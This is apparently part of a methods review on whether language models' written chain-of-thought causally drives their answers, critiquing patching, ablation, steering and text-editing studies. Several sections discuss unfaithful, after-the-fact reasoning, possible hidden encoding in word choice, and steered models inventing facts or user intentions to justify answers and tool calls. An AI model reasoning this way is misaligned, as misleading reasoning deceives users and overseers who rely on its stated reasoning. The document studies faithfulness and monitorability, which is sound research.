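In the Zorvan problem, a patch on the first step changes the answer from "Tibra" to "Ulmen". A researcher could describe the cause at three levels of detail:

| Description | What it leaves open or leaves out |
|---|---|
| The model had different reasoning to read | Which part of the reasoning mattered |
| Step 1 named Dasko and not Melk | Nothing, if every activation that encodes "Dasko" leads to "Ulmen" |
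| The activation at layer 8 was this exact vector | What would happen with any other vector |

Patching from a single donor can't distinguish between these descriptions, because it supplies only one new activation and one new answer. Similarly, showing the pigeon only scarlet and cyan can't establish whether it responds to red or only to scarlet.

A description of the whole chain of thought combines things that an experimenter could vary separately, such as the names, their order, the length of the text and whether there is any reasoning at all. The exact vector, by contrast, is too detailed. Geiger and colleagues point out that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, because they can read every weight and activation. These facts don't give people an explanation they can understand.

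The right level also depends on which effect is being explained. The final answer might depend only on the name, while the wording of step 2 also depends on the wording of step 1.

### Four donors

To find out whether content is the variable that matters, an experimenter can vary the content and the wording separately. Suppose the Zorvan prompt also says that the friend of Daskel is Ostrin. The experimenter patches step 1 from four donor runs:

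| Donor | What its step says | Answer if content matters | Answer if the exact word matters | Answer if rough wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, same words | "Dasko" | Ulmen | Ulmen | Ulmen |
| Same content, other words | "Pirrel", which only the donor's prompt gives as another name for Dasko | Ulmen | Not Ulmen | Not Ulmen |
| Different content, similar words | "Daskel" | Ostrin | Ostrin | Ulmen |
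| Unrelated text | A few words from a recipe | Neither | Neither | Neither |

"Same content" here means that the donors match the step the patch is supposed to introduce. If they matched the recipient's original step, the predicted result would be no change, so a patch that did nothing would also pass.

The results support content as the patched variable only if they are "Ulmen", "Ulmen", "Ostrin" and neither name, in that order. If the unrelated text also produced "Ulmen", the model might output that name whenever something disturbs it. Each donor's own final answer should differ from the predicted answer, so that a stored answer can't produce the same pattern.

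In practice the results would be rates. If the same words produced "Ulmen" in 75% of cases and other words did so in 70%, the wording would hardly matter. If the second rate were 30%, the answer would depend partly on the word itself. A low rate with "Pirrel" could also mean that the model hasn't yet connected Pirrel with Dasko at the patched layer, so the experimenter should try several layers. The test is easier with arithmetic, because the prompt doesn't have to explain that "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" are the same number.

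The paraphrased donor also helps test whether a model encodes its real argument in its choice of words. Paraphrasing should destroy such a code, so an effect that survives it probably comes from the content that readers see.

The experimenter must also distinguish a patch that leaves the answer unchanged from one that breaks the output. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a change of answer as a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. The same rule would work here with "Tibra", "Ulmen" and "Ostrin" as the candidates.

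Existing studies include parts of this test. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a shuffled-token donor that keeps a rule and changes the tokens, but the rule comes from examples in the prompt, not from a written step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies chain-of-thought activations into runs without reasoning on 32 arithmetic word problems. Its donors include activations from the same question, activations from a different random question, and randomly generated activations.

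Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used no donor that expressed the same content in different words, and made-up names have no synonyms. Their flip rate therefore can't distinguish the effect of patching the content from the effect of patching the word. This matters little for lookups, where the word is the only content, but it matters more for a step such as "the triangle has a right angle", which a model could write in many ways.

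A patch can fail to produce the exact predicted answer even when it leaves the rest of the output intact. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patched the eight tokens before a model computed one column of an arithmetic problem, in two versions of the model from different stages of training. On 64 controlled problems, the patch at layer 27 changed the log-probability margin of the predicted digit by an average of −0.006 and −0.016, tiny changes in the wrong direction. It never produced the complete predicted answer, although the other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases. An exploratory test on 15 natural problem pairs found positive effects on the digit, but the sample was very small.

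### Patches that only swap a word

Before the first layer of a transformer such as LLaMA, the state at each position is the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, so overwriting it has the same effect as editing the text. After a few layers, the state also contains information from earlier positions, but much of it may still only identify the token.

An early patch can therefore be good evidence that the answer depends on a word in the text, even if it shows little about how the model represents the step. The lookup patch was at layer 8 of 36, so it could mostly amount to swapping one word for another, which would explain why it usually had the same effect as the text edit.

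An experimenter can check whether the patch depends on more than the word "Dasko" by copying the word's activation from outside the reasoning, such as from the list of facts in the prompt. If that activation works as well as the one from the donor's step, the patch needs only the word. If it works less well, the difference shows how much the activation's context contributes. Repeating this at later layers would show where the step starts to contain more than its words, provided that later positions haven't already used its information at earlier layers.

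### What a fall in probability shows

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patch whole stretches of reasoning. For each layer, they calculate how far two patches lower the log-probability of a given answer:

reasoning drop = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after patching the reasoning tokens))

control drop = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after patching other tokens))

The control patches an equal number of tokens outside the reasoning. The mediation index is then

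index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

They set the index to 0 if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and they never let the denominator fall below 0.001.

If the reasoning drop is 0.6 and the control drop is 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5. In the first case, patching the reasoning makes the answer 45% less probable, and in the second only 0.6% less. The index measures how specific the drop is to the reasoning tokens, so a high score can come from a tiny effect.

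On StrategyQA, the average across layers ranged from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.1230 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. The analysis used only 20 questions by default. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. On 20 grade-school math problems, DialoGPT-large scored between 0 and 0.868, averaging about 0.37.

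The models didn't write the reasoning in these tests. For StrategyQA, it consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step". For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the text was only that sentence. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call the near-zero TruthfulQA scores a "near-total bypass" of the reasoning, although that sentence contains no reasoning.

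The token positions don't match well either. According to the paper, each patch copies activations from the same positions in the prompt without reasoning. In that shorter prompt, the question is followed by "Final answer:" and the answer. Some reasoning tokens could therefore receive activations that contain the correct answer, which would hide the damage from losing the reasoning.

Even a perfectly executed version of the experiment would show only that the tokens matter, not what information they carry, because the index tracks only the original answer. Blindfolding a pigeon would likewise show that it uses its eyes, but not that it responds to red. At most, these results support the claim that, in some models and layers, activations on supplied explanatory text affect the answer's probability more than activations elsewhere do.

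### Moving a state or restarting the reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas ask whether a single activation contains enough information to solve a problem. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, they patched the activation of each chain-of-thought token, at every other layer, into a direct-answer run.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
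|---|---|---|
| Correct with a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each problem allows so many patches. A chain of 100 tokens and 16 possible layers give 1,600 patches per problem. If each patch independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.97% of problems. The success rate per patch is more informative, and in LLaMA it was between 18.2% and 32.7%, depending on the layer.

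Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and the model still gave the right answer in only 20.7% of those cases. So something in the activation matters, but the replacement removes everything the activation contained, including the meaning of the step, the topic and the instruction to reason step by step.

That instruction is probably important, because many successful patches made LLaMA start writing out its reasoning again:

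| What LLaMA wrote after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| Brief reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only a final answer, it did little better than the 8.7% it achieved without a patch. Activations from verbs succeeded more often (41.8%) than those from the results of calculations (19.2%), although one would expect the results to contain the solution. The activation from a word such as "find" may simply make the model start explaining its work, which then lets it solve the problem from the question still in the prompt.

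One of their examples asks how many jellyfish five springs create in four hours. The original reasoning contained a multiplication error. Patching the activation at the token "jelly" after the first layer led the model to write the correct calculation, 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000. The model has done very little computation by that layer, so the activation is unlikely to contain the solution that the written reasoning missed.

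A donor from a different question would help separate these explanations. If the activation at "find" in a problem about buses worked just as well when patched into a problem about jellyfish, the patch would be restarting the reasoning, not transferring the solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results support the claim that some chain-of-thought activations can help a direct-answer run reach the right answer, often by making it reason in writing. They don't show that the activation holds the content of a stated step, or that the original run used it.

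### Features from a prompt with worked examples

Features from a sparse autoencoder are finer units to patch than whole activations. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched such features in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 pairs of prompts per condition. One prompt in each pair contained only a math problem, while the other, which they call the chain-of-thought condition, also contained three examples with worked solutions. They moved features from one prompt to the other at layer 2, on the last token.

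In the larger model, moving features from the prompt with examples made the correct answer more probable. With one type of dictionary, two features raised its log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the smaller model, the same kind of patch didn't help and often made the correct answer less probable.

Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much they differed between the prompts, but patching randomly chosen features often worked better than patching the top-ranked ones. They infer that the useful information is spread across many features. The result could also come from a problem with the method. They trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, so features with the same number in the two dictionaries need not represent the same thing. If they encoded each prompt with its own dictionary, the patch would have mixed unrelated features.

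They also measured only the correct answer's probability. Worked examples show a model that it should produce a number, so the patch might have made wrong numbers more probable too. Comparing the correct answer's probability with that of a plausible wrong answer would test this.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. But they patched the model before it had written any reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether an answer depends on a written step. At most, it supports the claim that features from a prompt with worked examples can make the correct answer more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

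### When the mapping does the work

If a whole activation contains more than the step's content, a researcher can look for the part that encodes that content. DAS does this by rotating the activation into new coordinates, replacing some of them with the donor's, and rotating back. A model might encode the content in a more complicated way, which may seem to justify replacing the rotation with a more flexible mapping.

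Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the result meaningless. If the mapping can be any reversible function, it can align a network with any algorithm for the task under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
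4. The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how this can happen. Since every input has its own activation, a flexible mapping can determine the input from the activation and calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires. After the exchange, it can return an activation that leads to the predicted output. In the Zorvan problem, such a mapping could match the donor's activation to its prompt, calculate that the prompt's step names Dasko, and return an activation that produces "Ulmen". The network wouldn't need to represent the step, because the mapping would do the lookup.

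The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of choosing between two names, such as Mary and John. With flexible mappings, the exchange produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training.

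This is closely related to Franklin-Hall's complaint that theories of causation based on interventions accept almost anything as a variable. A flexible mapping can define a variable that fits any hypothesis, so a claim about a step's content requires restricting the mapping.

Sutter and colleagues suggest limiting the mapping to linear functions if there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant features linearly. In their experiments, the success of linear mappings increased with the model's ability, as expected if the mappings were recovering something the model had learned. But linear mappings sometimes did better than the model, so they too can contribute part of the solution. They can also miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly.

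Requiring the mapping to generalize is a better restriction because it doesn't depend on knowing how the model encodes the content. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed, a problem that tests on new sentences with familiar names hadn't revealed. A researcher studying reasoning steps should therefore run the four-donor test on names and wordings that were not in the mapping's training data. If the predicted pattern appears on these inputs but not in a model with random weights, that is good evidence that the mapping found content the model uses.

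## What ablation and steering can show

In the lookup experiment, the replacement activation came from a run on almost the same prompt. Ablation and steering have no matched run to copy from, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value when ablating a step, or a direction and strength when steering. The result can depend as much on these choices as on the model.

### Choosing a replacement value

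Ablation usually replaces an activation with zero, its mean, or its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth option, a constant trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

An invented model has two activations, A and s. A is 5 on every input, while s is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The model answers "yes" if A + s is greater than 5. Both answers are equally common.

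| What the experimenter replaces | A + s when "yes" is right | A + s when "no" is right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| A with zero | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| A with its mean, 5 | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| s with its mean, 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Zero ablation makes A look as important as s, while mean ablation makes it look unimportant. Both results are correct. The model fails if A is zero, but A is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The content of a reasoning step differs from problem to problem, so a claim that the model depends on that step is about an activation that varies, like s. Zero ablation doesn't distinguish such activations from constant ones like A.

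*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why this matters in transformers. Components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push later ones outside their normal range. With zero ablation, the experimenters had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance.

Mean ablation can fail too, because the mean may be a value the component never takes. Suppose a component is −2 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and later layers respond only to its size. Its mean is 0, so mean ablation breaks the model. Resampling does no harm, because it gives the component a value of −2 or 2, which have the same size.

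### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat one input as another or create a conflict unlike anything in its training.

For example, suppose a model relies on one activation to answer yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.11. Resampling the activation supplies the right signal half the time and the opposite signal otherwise, so the probability is 90% or 10% and the average loss is 1.20. Replacing the activation with the best constant leaves the probability at 50%, with a loss of 0.69. Both replacements remove all the information about the input, so the difference of 0.51 comes from spoofing. This is almost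 half of the loss that resampling adds.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member. They also ablated components of GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing with the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of the damage from the usual methods came from the inserted value. Taking the replacement from a matched prompt with different names was much better, since the best constant did 88.9% as much damage.

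The best constant may not be a value the component naturally takes, and training could find one that works through a hidden pathway. Ablating with this constant shows how well the model could do without the component's information, which may be better than it would do in any natural state.

"Necessary" therefore means something different for each method:

| Replacement | What a large loss shows |
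|---|---|
| Zero | The model can't work with this activation at zero |
| Mean | The model needs the activation to vary, or can't cope with its average |
| Resampled value | The model lacks the right information, or follows the wrong information |
| Best constant | No single value can replace the information that varies with the input |

A small loss doesn't show that the model ignores the component on ordinary runs, since a backup may have taken over.

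In the Zorvan problem, resampling the first step might replace "Melk" with "Dasko", and the probability of "Tibra" would fall. That fall alone wouldn't show that the model needs the step to reach "Tibra", because the wrong name might also lower the probability in a model that could have found the guard in the prompt. A constant that conveys only "some name goes here" would be a better test of whether the model can do without the step. The flip-to-target patch is deliberate spoofing, so it tests whether the model follows a step, not whether it needs one.

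### Resampling to test a whole hypothesis

Resampling is more informative if a hypothesis determines which values to exchange. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research developed such a test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The hypothesis must state what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. The experimenter swaps these activations at random and checks whether the model's behavior stays the same.

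If the model uses only the name in step 1, replacing the activation with one from any other problem whose first step names Melk should leave the answer as "Tibra". If the answer often changed, something besides the name would matter.

Passing can be very weak evidence for a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, no activations can be swapped, so it always passes. Passing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis is that more of the model is irrelevant.

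### Direction and strength in steering

Steering requires a direction, which researchers often find by comparing averages. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning and sorted them by the model's eventual answer. They then subtracted one group's average from the other's:

w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

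While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they added a multiple of w to the activation at every new token:

steered activation = activation + αw

At strength α = 1, this would move an average "no" activation to the average for "yes". Cox and colleagues used strengths from 2 to 20 in each direction, but often had to stop early because the model no longer gave a readable answer.

How unnatural these strengths are depends on how much activations normally vary. On questions about social norms, w separated the two groups in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.996. If both groups form bell curves of equal width along w, their averages are about 3.75 standard deviations apart. Steering an average "no" activation at α = 2 then moves it 3.75 standard deviations beyond the average "yes", and α = 8 moves it about 26 beyond. On logical deduction, the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B was 0.688, so under the same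 assumption the averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart and α = 2 stays within ordinary variation. These estimates apply to the position before the reasoning, and the normal range at later tokens may differ.

The same steering strength can also mean different things in different papers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) first scale each direction to length 1, so their strength of 5 is a fixed distance, not five times the natural difference between two groups.

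An effect at several times the natural range shows that a direction can control the answer. To learn whether it normally does, an experimenter needs a dose-response curve, which shows how the answer changes as the strength rises from zero through the natural range. Suppose that the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" averages −3 on ordinary "no" runs and 3 on ordinary "yes" runs. Two invented models could respond to steering like this:

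| Strength | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.9 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

A test at strength 8 alone would flip both answers and make the models look the same. At strength 1, the direction accounts for four of the six logits that separate ordinary "yes" and "no" runs in model 1, but for almost none of them in model 2. Even a result like model 1's would not show what the direction represents, because questions with different answers may also differ in topic or wording, and subtracting averages picks up those differences too.

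### Steering an answer before the reasoning

The main alternative to faithful reasoning is that the model chooses its answer first and then writes reasoning to fit. Cox and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

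A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues used w as a probe before the model had done any reasoning, and could usually predict its final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. Logical deduction was the exception, where the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88.

They then steered the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. This flipped more answers than an equally large push in a random perpendicular direction. The random pushes still had a substantial effect, which generally levelled off near 50%, as it would if the model had started guessing.

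The reasoning often changed along with the answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer that a sentence about him was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the new answer follows from a false premise. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them.

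They argue that confabulation requires working reasoning, so steering can't simply have broken the model. This is convincing for the coherent cases, but many cases weren't coherent. They checked the consistency of their judge, another language model, on 200 outputs. It had initially labeled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, and had put 108 in a third group with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

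Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.9. The experimenters built a direction from the same position and added it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. For Qwen3-4B on one benchmark, the shares of "no tool" decisions that flipped were:

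| Strength, in multiples of the average difference | With written reasoning | Without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 14% |
| 8 | 38% | 18% |
| 12 | 62% | 29% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the size of the added vector alone doesn't explain the effect. The experimenters steered another model, GLM-Z1-9B, with up to 30 times the average difference on a second benchmark, and 79% of "no tool" decisions flipped.

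In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and made the call. On the first benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering flipped Qwen towards a tool call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen's reasoning justified the call with invented facts or user intentions.

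### Was the reasoning written after the fact?

These experiments show that steering an early answer changes the final one, but for several reasons this does not establish that the model wrote its reasoning after deciding.

First, Cox and colleagues applied the steering at every generated token, including those that stated the answer. They acknowledge that it may have biased the choice of answer directly. Such a bias would produce non-entailment, because the model could reason normally and then pick the wrong letter.

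Steering could also change the answer by changing the reasoning text. Cox and colleagues think that their directions represent general concepts such as "plausible" more than specific answers. Steering towards "plausible" might lead the model to write that Messi plays basketball. The model might then work out its answer from that sentence, in which case the answer would still depend on the reasoning, even though steering caused the false premise.

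In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the written reasoning cut the flip rate at the highest steering strength from 62% to 29%. Either steering worked partly through the written reasoning, or it had more effect with reasoning because the model generated more steered tokens. Neither explanation fits a decision that the model had already settled before it started writing.

Another problem is that even steering at four times the average natural difference flipped only 3–16% of decisions in the settings with written reasoning where the experimenters used that strength. A change of natural size along the same direction would probably flip even fewer. The model may also encode its early preference in other directions, but these results give little reason to think that this direction normally determines the decision.

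Finally, an early activation that predicts the model's answer could hold a hypothesis that the reasoning goes on to check, rather than a commitment to that answer. Similarly, a doctor who suspects flu as soon as a patient walks in may usually be right, but can still change the diagnosis after a test.

Cox and colleagues found that models could often reach the same answers without their written reasoning, but that misleading reasoning could still change those answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronism task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52–78% of answers.

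A better experiment would steer only before the reasoning begins, at natural strengths, and then stop. The experimenter would also give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model, and combine the original reasoning with the early steering:

| Reasoning | Early steering | If the answer was already settled | If the answer comes from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | New answer | Original answer |
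| From the steered run | No | Original answer | New answer |

Cox and colleagues also steered the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, with negligible effect. They suggest that such models rely more on what they write. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results show that reasoning models aren't generally immune to steering, although they measured decisions about tools rather than answers to questions.

### When the answer appears

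Probes can show when an answer becomes readable, which helps test whether there was an early answer to steer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the reasoning works out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000.

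On problems of this form, the best probe identified the final answer 17.8–26.0% of the time before the reasoning and 93.2–100% of the time during it, across nine models. The intermediate value B was partly readable beforehand, with accuracies of 28.9–67.4%. The same pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B on a harder version with three calculations. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe identified its value more than 44% of the time.

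Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the written text fixed and had the model generate a single number. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the relevant recent reasoning often made the model give the answer to the problem the activations came from, while patching the original problem statement had little effect.

The patches alone don't rule out an answer reached before the written reasoning, because the written steps could override a conflicting signal from the prompt that the model normally uses. Probing found little sign of such an early answer, though it could have missed one that the model encoded nonlinearly. Together, the results are good evidence that the answer depends on the written steps in these problems. The word "faithfully" in the title implies more than that, and Kudo and colleagues deliberately leave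 out how the prompt shapes the reasoning.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differ. On Cox and colleagues' questions about social norms, writing out the reasoning changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model, so the models could easily have had an answer before they began reasoning. On logical deduction, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, and early answers were harder to predict. Training also affects how much models rely on written reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that, on analytical and commonsense problems, models trained on the outputs of other reasoning models relied heavily on their written reasoning. Other reasoning models, and models trained to follow instructions, often wrote it only after settling on an answer.

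An answer can also settle partway through the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the answer's logits after each step and often found a sudden shift to a stable answer well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), decisions changed six times on average before they settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. The transition came later in *Why2Speak* (2026), where probes for a decision scored 0.64–0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about as well as a prediction from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end. When an answer settles midway, the earlier steps may matter while the later ones don't, so a single verdict on the whole chain of thought would be wrong.

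However, a model hasn't always decided on an answer that a probe can decode. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at moments just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. Their probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. But for Qwen3-8B on a different task, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention.

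In an exploratory test on Qwen3.5-4B, Han and colleagues also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The next name changed to the intended one in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. So an intervention can control what a model writes next without controlling its final answer. This distinction matters less for Kudo and colleagues' problems, because the number the model is about to write is usually the result it has just calculated.

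Hints are a harder case. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. Before the model began reasoning, the probes did about as well as a language model that read the full chain of thought. The model had not necessarily fixed its answer by then, because the hint could instead bias the reasoning step by step. Probes could identify the hinted option at the start and end of the reasoning, but did little better than chance in the middle. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that unfaithful reasoning often isn't purely after-the-fact justification.

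### Steering a model to be more faithful

Some researchers use steering to change how much a model discloses, which is different from measuring whether its ordinary reasoning is faithful. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, an ICLR workshop paper, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found directions associated with faithful reasoning and steered along them. They report recovering up to 46% of "monitorability", with side effects below 5%.

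The 46% is a share of the responses that were unfaithful without steering, and side effects are measured separately. Nguyen and colleagues show why both figures matter. They added hints that pointed to wrong answers and counted how often the reasoning mentioned them. When the hint was a professor's opinion, steering Gemma-3 12B on difficult science questions made 22% of responses start mentioning it and 16% stop, a net gain of only 6 percentage points.

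The effect was larger for the same model and hint on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Among responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the hinted answer about as often with steering (35%) as without it (32%), so steering seems to have increased disclosure more than reliance on the hint. In two smaller models, steering had little overall effect.

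Even a large gain wouldn't show how the unsteered model reached its answers, because the more candid text comes from the steered model. Some of the new mentions of a hint may also describe an influence that didn't exist, since Nguyen and colleagues included questions on which the hint hadn't changed the answer.

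## Editing or resampling the written reasoning instead

Patching, ablation and steering all insert activations that the model didn't compute from its input. An experimenter can avoid this by editing the chain of thought and letting the model compute its own activations from the new text. In the Zorvan problem, "Step 1: Melk" would become "Step 1: Dasko", and the model would continue from there. This also removes the need for a donor run. But the model might never have written the edited transcript, and it may process an odd transcript differently from its own.

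### Cutting and corrupting the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that many researchers still use. They took chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for multiple-choice questions and changed them in four ways: cutting a chain short and asking for the answer, putting a mistake into one sentence and having the model rewrite the rest, rewording the chain, or replacing it with dots.

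The effects varied widely by task. The full chain of reasoning, compared with none, changed over 60% of answers to algebra problems but under 10% on three sets of science questions. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet these answers were the second most sensitive to cuts and mistakes in the reasoning. So reasoning can affect many answers without making more of them right. Lanham and colleagues didn't consider any single test conclusive, and designed each to rule out one way that reasoning can be unfaithful.

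An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may work out missing steps internally after a cut, or write a correction after a mistake, as it often did in the addition experiment. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine models, including wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and random characters. On 600 competition problems that every model had solved before the changes, the models usually still reached the right answer, but recovering from some changes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

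Rewording can also disrupt the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that it hardly affected accuracy, which suggested that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. But in newer reasoning models, von Recum and colleagues found that rewording lowered accuracy. It tended to remove phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models catch mistakes. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore weak evidence of a hidden code, because it may come from losing these phrases, which any reader can see.

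### When the last line gives the answer

Many tests corrupt part of a finished chain and leave the rest in place. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that the results can depend mostly on where the chain states its answer. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of grade-school math problems correctly when given worked solutions. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced accuracy to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it.

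The last steps seem to matter most, perhaps because each solution ended with a sentence of the form "The answer is X". When Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the last third only reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%. The model needed the solution, since it got just 6% right from the question alone.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the final line separately:

| Reasoning | Final line | Correct answers | Answers that match the wrong line |
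|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | – |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | – |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 56% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 95% |

Garcia's conclusion that the reasoning matters far less than the final line holds in the first two rows, where a correct line makes up for bad reasoning. But when the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%. A correct final line can therefore hide a substantial effect of the reasoning, just as one intact copy of a number can hide the effect of editing another.

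The problem was much smaller in the largest model. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The rate also depended on the format. With another version of the problems, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, and 2% of the time when the wrong answer appeared before the question.

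Removing the line can have side effects. When Garcia first replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B flipped the sign of its answer on 94 of 100 problems. With a more neutral replacement, accuracy was 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions. Garcia attributes this drop to the missing answer. But the same model got 94% right when the final line was removed and the only stated answer was a wrong one placed before the question. The replacement sentence therefore probably caused much of the drop, which makes it a fat-handed intervention on text.

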